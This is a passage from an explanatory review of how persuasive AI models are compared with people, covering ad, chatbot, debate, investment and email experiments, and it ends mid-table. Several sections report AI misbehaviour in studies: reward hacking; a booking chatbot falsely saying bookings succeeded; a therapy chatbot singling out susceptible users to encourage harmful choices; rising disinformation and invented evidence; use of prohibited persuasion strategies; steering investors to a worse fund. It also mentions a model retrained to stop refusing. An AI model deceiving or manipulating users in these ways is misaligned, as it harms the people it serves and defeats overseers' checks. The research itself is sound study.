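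Better wording may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which gave Facebook's software more to choose from, and the software favours versions that do well. The training data have a problem that Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised about psychological targeting. Facebook's software chose who saw each text, so some texts may have done better because they reached more receptive people. Random assignment protects the comparison between advertisers from this problem, but not the pairs of texts used to train the reward model.

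Jiang and colleagues used clicks, which don't always lead to sales, because purchases were too rare to give a reliable signal. *RELATE* (2026) describes a system that also rewards the conversion rate, the share of people who buy or sign up after clicking.

AdLlama was trained in only one round, on old data, so it did not learn from the results of its own adverts. Even so, too much training made its text repetitive or irrelevant while its scores kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. The team dealt with it by choosing a version from a suitable point in training.

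### What clicks add to general knowledge

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used 17,681 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy to test whether click data helps a model predict which message will win, beyond what it has learned from reading about persuasion. In one experiment, "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" drew clicks from 0.6% of viewers, while a headline for the same article that cast Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to fracking drew clicks from 1.2%.

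GPT-4 picked the best headline in 38% of tests, and in at most 40% when the prompt included examples. A much smaller version of Llama 3 trained on Upworthy's click records picked it in 47%. The click records therefore contained useful information that GPT-4 either lacked or failed to apply.

Newer models may still have this weakness. For *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from the company Squoosh, Dooskin (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash predict the winners of 330 real web-page tests from screenshots. Its agreement with the results was 0.14 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance. GPT-4 did much better at forecasting the results of survey experiments. Competing headlines and web pages often differ only slightly, which probably makes the winner harder to predict.

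### Rewarding a chatbot for users' approval

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot using the heart emojis that users can add to its replies. Users add a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

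In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes when the user had shown no wish to leave. The model had learned to say goodbye because users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation.

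The experiment shows that feedback can change how real people respond to a chatbot. It did not measure whether the chatbot changed their beliefs or their behaviour outside the chat.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied more harmful effects, but only with users simulated by other language models, which gave approval or disapproval. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded.

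In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use. Most rated sensible advice higher, but a minority preferred encouragement to do what they wanted. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice, because this earned the most approval.

The chatbot identified susceptible users from background information in the conversation, which usually hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. It still identified them when the background did not mention gullibility. The chatbot could use any detail that reliably distinguished susceptible users from the others, so it did not need to learn in general who is easy to influence.

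Safeguards only partly worked. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began to discourage people from booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic, and real users might notice or punish the chatbots' harmful behaviour.

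### Competing for simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small versions of Qwen and Llama to compete for customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people, who chose between two messages and explained their choices. One method trained the models on only the winning messages. A second also trained them to predict the explanations, which could help them learn what had made a message work.

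With the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's in 55.9% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Both shares rose even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

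Success did not always come with more deception. Llama's social media posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

El and Zou also tested one result on real people, who compared product descriptions from the original and trained versions of Llama. In 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), participants chose the trained model's description as the one more likely to make them buy. This is close to the simulated result, but the participants did not make actual purchases.

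Feedback can also override what a model has been told about persuasion. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small versions of Qwen act as prosecutors in historical London trials. A larger Qwen model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict, and the prosecutors' reward was the change in that probability. Against a sceptical juror that began with a 10% chance of convicting, training raised the smaller prosecutor's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

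The researchers then gave the prosecutors definitions of 42 persuasion strategies, including 11 they considered unacceptable. Before training, the definitions reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per trial by 6% in one model and 14% in the other, but the benefit faded as training continued. A prosecutor could correctly identify a strategy as prohibited in its written reasoning just before using it. Directly penalising unacceptable strategies cut their use by more than half, but prosecutors trained this way were less persuasive than those trained without a penalty.

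People may not respond to invented evidence as the simulated juror did. In the *Levers* study, telling Llama to invent evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive to human participants.

### Persuasion across successive training stages

The October 2026 study by Dalmiere and colleagues tested its models on people. The researchers began with a version of Llama that others had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally to prefer the more successful of two arguments for the same claim. An existing Anthropic dataset recorded how far each argument had changed readers' opinions.

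The average change in attitude on the study's scale was 0.10 after the conspiracy training, 0.18 after the imitation training and 0.19 after the final stage. The imitation stage added 0.30 in Cohen's d, and the final stage added 0.03.

The null result is weak evidence against feedback. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.06 for the effect of the final stage, so it could have added about three-quarters as much as the imitation stage. The last two stages also used the same collection of arguments, and the model may already have learned most of what it could from them. The researchers did not repeat the cycle by testing the model's new arguments and training it on the results.

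GPT-4 was no more persuasive than neutral text in this study, even with a persuasive prompt and personal details about the reader. This makes the results hard to compare with those of other experiments, in which GPT-4 did change opinions.

### Whether feedback makes research unnecessary

Every writing model in these studies, like those in the *Levers* study, had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the studies don't show that a model can learn to influence people without psychology.

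| Study | Starting model | Whose responses trained it | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 2 | Facebook users | Facebook users |
| Han and colleagues | Llama 3 | Chatbot users | Chatbot users |
| Williams and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3 | Simulated users | Simulated users |
| El and Zou | Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 | Simulated audiences | Simulated audiences, and people for one sales test |
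| Wei and colleagues | Qwen3 | Simulated juror | Simulated juror |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | Readers in an earlier study | 835 people |

The comparisons show that feedback can improve results without any new research, but not that the research the models had already read was irrelevant.

Training a model on persuasion research could help it learn faster from feedback, because feedback can reward only messages that the model writes. Suppose one type of appeal is especially effective. If a model trained on the research uses it in 1 draft out of 20, a batch of 12 drafts has a 46% chance of including it at least once. If a model without that training uses it in 1 draft out of 1,000, the chance is only 1.2%. Both models might eventually learn the appeal, but the second would need far more attempts.

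A model trained on feedback from a simulated audience can still pick up psychological research indirectly. GPT-4o-mini may have learned how customers react partly from psychology, so a model trained on its choices could absorb some of that knowledge. Some developers do this deliberately. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) aim to train persuaders against "psychologically grounded" simulated people. Training on real customers' clicks doesn't bring in research this way.

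Research might also help a model learn the right lesson from feedback. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, argues that prompting alone does not usually produce engaging content, and that the standard solution is to train models on test results. But *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that this training raised the share of headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%, as the model learned to overuse a word that had helped a few headlines.

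The proposed remedy is to give the model explanations that have been tested for why headlines attract readers, such as the curiosity gap (the urge to find out something you have just realised you don't know). If a model given these explanations won more live tests than one trained only on test results, that would be evidence that explanations add something to feedback. It would be evidence for the value of journals only if the explanations came from published research rather than the company's own tests.

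### Why private behavioural data may matter more than journals

A journal article usually reports the average effect of a few messages on a few hundred or thousand people. To train AdLlama, Meta collected about 5.5 million texts, each with at least 2,000 views, so the total was at least 11 billion views. Data on this scale can reveal differences too small for most psychology experiments to detect. Such data also describe a company's own customers and include messages that failed, which journals are less likely to publish.

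Ordinary training text contains many messages but often leaves out how people responded to them. Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Content And Behavior Models*, addressed this by adding records of clicks, likes and purchases to a model's training text. A company with such records can give its model information that it could not get from ordinary text alone.

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) warns that the records can also be misleading, because outside events can affect both what a company writes and how people respond. For example, a charity may write about floods only after a flood, when people are already more willing to give. A model trained on the donations might wrongly predict that flood appeals always work best. Randomized tests avoid this problem, and other researchers have used them to train models to write email subject lines.

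Private data are least useful when an organization has no history with its audience. A new charity, or one writing for a new audience, must start from general knowledge, so psychological research may matter more in these cases.

To find out whether feedback can replace the literature, researchers would need to add feedback training to the ideal test of dependence. They would train an ordinary model and its deprived twin on the same customer responses, then compare the two before and after. In the earlier example, the ordinary model moved people by 10 points and the twin by 8, a dependence of 2 points. If feedback training raises the ordinary model to 14, the twin's final result shows what the feedback has done:

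| Twin after feedback training | Remaining dependence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 0 points | Feedback has replaced what the literature contributed |
| 12 points | 2 points | Feedback has helped both models equally |
| 10 points | 4 points | The literature has made feedback more useful |

Repeating the test with 10,000, 100,000 and a million responses would show how much private data the twin needs to catch up. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

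A company could run a cheaper version with a single pretrained model. It would train one copy further on psychology papers, another on customer records, a third on both, and a fourth on unrelated text, then randomly assign customers to receive messages from one of the copies. The test could show whether a company that already has the records gains anything from adding more research. It could not measure how much the model's persuasive power depends on psychological research, because all four copies would already have been trained on some psychology.

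## AI against skilled human persuaders in conversation

The cancer charity could also ask whether a model is more persuasive than its best human fundraiser, regardless of where the model's skill comes from. Early experiments comparing models with people mostly found them about equally persuasive. In the largest recent experiment, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations.

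### The record up to 2025

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found that neither models nor people were detectably more persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 on Hedges' g, a measure similar to Cohen's d (95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09).

The individual results varied much more than chance would explain, so the average combines comparisons in which AI was truly more persuasive than people with others in which it was less so. Five of the 12 comparisons used older models (GPT-3 or GPT-3.5), and seven used a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the model and the subject, models did better against people in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated five effects from only 12 results,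 and they warn that the analysis may have fitted noise.

Many of the human opponents in early research were also weak persuaders. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) point out that previous studies took their human messages from non-experts on crowdsourcing sites, whose writing can be poor. These writers often had little incentive to try hard.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, addressed the problem of effort by paying human persuaders when they succeeded. In the first experiment, 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose an assigned answer. A random draw decided whether the assigned answer was right or wrong. Quiz takers knew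 only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help.

Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a person. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when arguing for right answers and 10.3 points when arguing for wrong ones. People working alone got 70% of the questions right, compared with 62% when a person argued for wrong answers and 55% when Claude did. Most people already knew the right answer, so there was more room to mislead them than to help them, which may partly explain why Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 did better than the first experiment's human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

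Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because quiz takers became harder to mislead. After quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

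These people had an incentive to persuade but no particular skill at it. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude averaged 70.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger human opponents for AI. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

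The first three experiments measured opinions on UK policies much as the *Levers* study had, but participants chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. Half of the persuasive conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all used the information prompt, which had worked best in the earlier study.

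The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a neutral conversation, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
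| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament ran for four rounds over three weeks, with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations. They earned £140 an hour but did no better than the tournament's top performers, perhaps because their experience was not in typed conversation.

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the group included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The researchers let them vote on which policy positions to argue for, gave them three weeks' notice, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered £1,000 to the best persuader in the group.

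A group average can hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, four points below AI. Because most persuaders held too few conversations for a precise estimate, the method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

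AI's lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the policy. Of those who began opposed to it, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the persuader group.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how much they had persuaded the other person in each conversation, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

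After coaching, the debaters wrote more like the AI, with messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The gap between the debaters and the AI, measured within each experiment, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

The researchers then held the AI to human speed and length. Before coaching, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI normally replied in under a second, with 294 words. The slowed version waited about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models follow a word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day:

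next day's limit = (51 − share of data collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

For example, if the average was 60 words when half the data were in, the next limit would be 42.

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI therefore lost its whole advantage over the best human group when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

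### Information and technique

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and was a better predictor than the number of words. When the AI was slowed, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them.

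The *Levers* study found a similar pattern for fact density among models, and here it holds among people too. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from these techniques. The researchers also did not compare the experts with an AI that used them.

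The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. The 54% increase was about 1.6 extra claims, which implies that coached debaters made only four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. If extra claims stopped helping after the first few, the full-speed AI, with 37, should not have beaten the slowed one. It seems more likely that the debaters got more out of each claim, by choosing it better or using it at a better moment. If so, they had a skill that the AI lacked or did not use, and the AI compensated by making more claims.

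Even persuasion by volume may work partly through psychology. More claims could give listeners more reasons to agree, or a better chance of hearing the one argument that suits them. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the possibility, which Petty and Cacioppo studied in the 1980s, that people take the number of arguments itself as a sign that the case is strong. A model could persuade people through this effect whether or not its training data included the research that describes it.

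In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that fact-based persuasion is good news about human reasonableness. This is less reassuring given that participants had trouble telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants felt they had learned as much from them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

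Models may also persuade better than people because they sound more certain. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than people did, and that this statistically accounted for part of its lead. In the expert study, the AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and was still more persuasive, so a confident tone is unlikely to be a general explanation.

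### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. In the earlier petition experiment, facts about an issue had changed people's attitudes but had been less effective than other strategies at getting them to sign. An AI that changes attitudes with facts might therefore be poor at raising money.

Hackenburg and colleagues chose a charity that suited the human persuaders, Save the Children. Their 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After talking with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

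Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The estimate of the AI's 14.7p lead is fairly precise, with a confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

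The AI's prompt named one strategy, giving concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Participants rated their partner on that strategy and on six others from the petition experiment, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. Its largest leads were on two strategies that were not in its prompt, helping people plan when and how to act (15.0 points) and leading them step by step towards a commitment (12.6 points). It led by 10.3 points on the strategy in its prompt.

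The model may have used several psychological techniques without being told to, as models often do in ordinary conversations. The ratings can't confirm this, because they measure participants' impressions rather than what the model wrote. Someone who has just decided to donate may remember the whole conversation as more moving and more practical than it was. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which suggests that a general good impression raised all the scores. To check whether the model used these techniques, independent judges could look for each one in the transcripts without knowing who had donated.

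The quantity of information explains most of the AI's lead in changing opinions, which leaves little for psychological technique to add. Technique may have mattered more for donations, but the experiment did not include a slowed AI or an AI with a different strategy, so it can't separate the effect of technique from that of information.

### Investment advice

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a decision with a correct answer. Participants first chose how much to invest in each of six periods, up to 100 units of experimental money. They then picked one of two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and fund B took 6 units and 3%. An investor's return was:

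final value = (payment − fixed fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth of the index

Both funds had the same growth, so only the fees determined which was better. With payments of 100, fund B was better because it left 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 units from each payment before growth, while fund A left 98 × 0.91 = 89.2. With payments of 45, fund A was better, by 39.1 to 37.8. The two funds were equal at payments of about 67.

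The advisers were either people with no special training or a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. A random draw decided which fund each adviser should promote. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that fund. The chatbot received no list of persuasion techniques. In one version, investors learned that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, could profit from their choice.

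| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Human advisers moved people both toward and away from that fund, and the chatbot moved them further. Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Herweg argues in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) that transparency about the use of AI is not enough and providers should have to align the advice with customers' interests.

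Greubel and colleagues also tested 200 self-described financial advisers as persuaders. This group came closer to the chatbot's performance but did not match it. The comparison was small and exploratory.

The chatbot and the human advisers sent similar numbers of messages and both talked about fees, so neither the number of messages nor the choice of arguments explains the chatbot's lead. The chatbot's replies did tend to be longer. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and these ratings accounted for much of the lead. But GPT-5 mini had also given the advice, so its ratings may be biased toward its own style.

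The stakes were also low. Choosing the worse fund cost investors less than 9p at average returns, so many may not have thought it worth checking the sums. People investing their savings might be more careful, although their decision would also be harder.

A simulated romance scam gives similar but weaker evidence. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 46% of participants complied with a request from an AI after a week of conversation, compared with 18% for human operators. Participants also trusted the AI more. According to WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), only 22 people took part, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

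### Why people argue less with an AI

An AI's advantage may come partly from how its audience behaves. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to a person.

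People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, many described an AI as having no real opinions, or as having a position that no argument could change. They apparently saw little point in arguing. Stanford University (2025) reports that Lu and Tormala also found people were more open to opposing views they attributed to AI.

This complicates the test with the slowed AI, which participants rated as 7.5 points more human-like than the fast version. If people argue more with partners who seem human, the slowed AI may have lost some of its advantage because it seemed more human, not only because it gave fewer facts. Long, instant replies may also leave people less time to think of objections. The researchers could test whether seeming human mattered by telling half of the participants that the slowed partner was an AI.

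People may argue less with an AI and still lose trust in it later. In the quiz experiment, people became wary of Claude after they recognized that its advice was bad, but they did not react this way to human persuaders. A sales chatbot might do very well in a first conversation and worse once customers have caught it in a mistake.

### Text, strangers and small sums

The expert study used typed conversation, the medium that suits AI best. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds writes about 34 words a minute, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. In spoken conversation, the debater could give several times as much information, and the AI could not go faster than a listener can follow. A canvasser at the door can also use tone of voice and facial expression. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that speech might not help human persuaders much, because other experiments have found little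 benefit from video over text or from attentive listening on video calls.

Some rules of the experiment also slowed the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real sales or campaign team would have prepared answers ready to send, which might reduce the gap. The persuaders did not include experienced salespeople or negotiators, or anyone the participants already knew. People may listen to a friend or their own doctor more than to a stranger.

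Participants received about £12 an hour, which raises the same doubt about paying people for their attention as in the petition experiment. Those in the donation experiment were giving away part of a £1 bonus, which is a much easier decision than setting up a monthly payment from their own account.

Most of the effect on opinions also faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

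## AI against human marketers in advertising and email

In typed conversation, AI gained much of its lead over people by supplying more facts faster. That helps less in an advert or a marketing email, which is short and which a professional can spend hours writing. In live trials of adverts and emails, AI has usually matched professional marketers and sometimes beaten them, often at a much lower cost. But the trials compared different things, and the AI often had a good deal of human help.

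### Three ways to compare AI with a marketer

Suppose the cancer charity wants to know whether a model could replace its fundraiser. It could compare their writing by sending the model's first draft to half of its supporters and the fundraiser's email to the other half. If the fundraiser instead picked the best of 20 AI drafts, the charity would be testing AI and human judgment together. It could also compare how much each email raises after labour costs, and a cheaper writer can come out ahead on that measure even with slightly worse emails.

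A charity that compares the best of many AI drafts with a fundraiser's only draft might conclude that AI writes better, even if the two write equally well. Suppose emails from both have an average click-through rate of 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points from one email to the next. If the charity could identify the best of 20 AI drafts, that email would have a rate of about 3.9% on average, compared with 3% for the fundraiser's draft.

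*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) distinguishes purely human and purely AI work from two kinds of collaboration. Many trials that report a result for "AI" tested a collaboration, because a person chose, checked or edited the model's output.

### Three trials of wine emails

The best evidence on sales comes from Wine Access, an online wine retailer that sends about 27,500 subscribers two emails a day, each about a single bottle. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago ran three randomized trials there, each lasting two weeks. According to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*, one group of customers received emails written by the company's three staff writers, who spent about three hours on each email. A second group received emails written by an AI that had the same facts about the wine, and a third received AI drafts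 that a person had edited.

Dubé (2025), in *Marketing Analytics in the Age of AI*, recalls that ChatGPT was "terrible" at this task in December 2023. It used clichés and poor grammar, and made up facts. So for the first two trials, the researchers trained a model on five years of the company's best-selling emails, plus artificial examples generated with GPT-4. By the third trial, Claude could do the job with only a simple prompt.

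The table shows how much more or less the company would earn in a year than with its staff writers, projected from each trial.

| Trial | AI used | AI alone, before writing costs | AI alone, after writing costs | Edited AI, before writing costs | Edited AI, after writing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Custom-trained model | −$196,000 | +$178,000 | −$393,000 | −$144,000 |
| September–October 2024 | Custom-trained model | −$254,000 | +$120,000 | +$46,000 | +$295,000 |
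| February–March 2025 | Claude | +$278,000 | +$652,000 | +$315,000 | +$564,000 |

In the first trial, the AI emails earned about 2.6% less than the writers' emails before costs, a difference that could be due to chance. Both roughly doubled profits compared with sending no email. After costs, the AI emails were more profitable only because each writer cost $125,000 a year. In the third trial, Claude's emails earned more even before costs. Chicago Booth Review reports that Claude's lead was statistically significant for the wines featured in the emails, and that projected annual profits were about $5.5 million for Claude and $5 million for the writers.

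Using AI saves a fixed amount on writers, but any loss of sales grows with the number of subscribers. In *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II*, their registration of the third trial, Dubé and Xu (2025) calculated that the writers would justify their cost if they earned 53 cents more per customer every two weeks than the AI. A retailer with ten times as many subscribers would need only about 5 cents more per customer. If the 2.6% gap in the first trial was real, the human writers would have been the better choice for a company with twice as many subscribers.

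The AI did not work entirely alone, since the registration specifies a human fact-checker for every group. The wines, prices and customers were also the same whoever wrote the emails. Dubé's slides put the AI's cost at only about $1,000 a year or less, but Chicago Booth Review puts the saving with Claude at 83% of the writers' cost, presumably because people still had to be paid to check its work.

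One of Claude's emails began, "When a 99-point wine appears at $40, you pay attention." A psychologist could call the expert score an appeal to authority, but Claude could have learned the technique from other wine merchants' adverts.

Other email trials have measured what AI adds to a company's usual process. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) describes three experiments at a video game company with more than a million users. AI revisions raised open rates by up to 22% and click rates by up to 20%, but the effects on long-term customer retention varied.

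### An Instagram campaign with nine rounds of testing

Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura built an AI system to make background images for an outdoor-activities company's adverts on Instagram. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports these average click-through rates:

| Source of the images | Average click-through rate | Standard deviation across images |
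|---|---|---|
| Daviet and Nishimura's system | 0.98% | 0.26 pp |
| AI that aimed only for attractive images | 0.78% | 0.41 pp |
| Professional designer | 0.65% | 0.31 pp |

The system searched through many possible landscapes. Daviet and Nishimura (2026) explain in their *Online Appendix* that one part of it predicted how many people would click on an image, and another predicted whether the company's managers would accept it as suitable for the brand. In each of nine rounds, the system chose the images that would most improve its predictions, and the researchers collected managers' judgments and Instagram users' clicks on them. The images that managers were likely to accept overlapped only a little with those likely to draw clicks, so finding images in both groups was a large part of the task.

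The campaign therefore tested AI combined with live data and human brand checks. A designer who learned from nine rounds of clicks might also have improved. The system was also a specialized model rather than a general one. It learned from 135,719 photographs how to lay out landscapes, and apparently used no research on persuasion.

In a follow-up during a busy booking season 18 months after the first test, the AI images had a click-through rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. The researchers had not retrained the system, so the follow-up shows that what it had learned was still useful, but its relative lead had shrunk from about 51% to 4%.

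### Display adverts on a large scale

The results of a single campaign can depend on one unusually good or bad designer. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *AI in disguise* by studying 305,121 adverts by 7,074 advertisers on Taboola, which places adverts on news sites and other websites. In summer 2023, Taboola released a free tool that made images with Stable Diffusion 2. Advertisers could choose among several versions, so this was again a test of AI with human selection.

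The researchers found 351 campaigns in which an advertiser had launched AI-made and human-made images for the same product on the same day. Across these campaigns, the AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, and the human-made images 0.65%. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared images only within the same campaign and launch day. By a rough calculation from their estimate, the effect of using an AI image was between a 13% fall in the click-through rate and a 6% rise.

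The two results can differ because some products attract more clicks than others. Suppose 1% of viewers click on adverts for a gadget and 0.5% click on adverts for a bank, whether AI or a person made the image. If the gadget accounts for 80% of the views of AI images and 20% of the views of human-made images, the overall click rate will be 0.9% for AI images and 0.6% for human-made ones. Comparing images within each campaign removes this difference.

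The Taboola data are from 2023, and image generators have improved greatly since. In later experiments by Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose and colleagues, adverts made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than experts' adverts, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. Using AI to modify the experts' adverts brought no significant improvement. The researchers think working within an existing design limited what the AI could do. This finding is compatible with the good results for edited emails in the later wine trials, where the AI wrote first and people made the changes.

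The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that the field test in that research used Google's display network. As in the Facebook personality campaigns, the network's software decides who sees each advert, so an AI-made picture could get more clicks because it was shown to people who click more.

Exner and colleagues argue that an advertiser should care about the combined effect of the image and the targeting, because both affect revenue. That is reasonable for someone choosing which advert to buy, but a researcher who wants to know which image is more persuasive has to separate the two effects. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), a study of adverts made by pairs of people and by people working with AI, tried to do this on the social network X. The researchers divided 2,000 adverts among 400 campaigns in separate areas,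 randomized by ZIP code. This stops the platform from moving an advert to the areas where it does best, but it can still choose which people within an area see the advert.

### From clicks to sales and profit

The advert with the most clicks may not sell the most. Suppose the charity shows each of two adverts to 10,000 people:

| Advert | Clicks | Share of clickers who donate | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|
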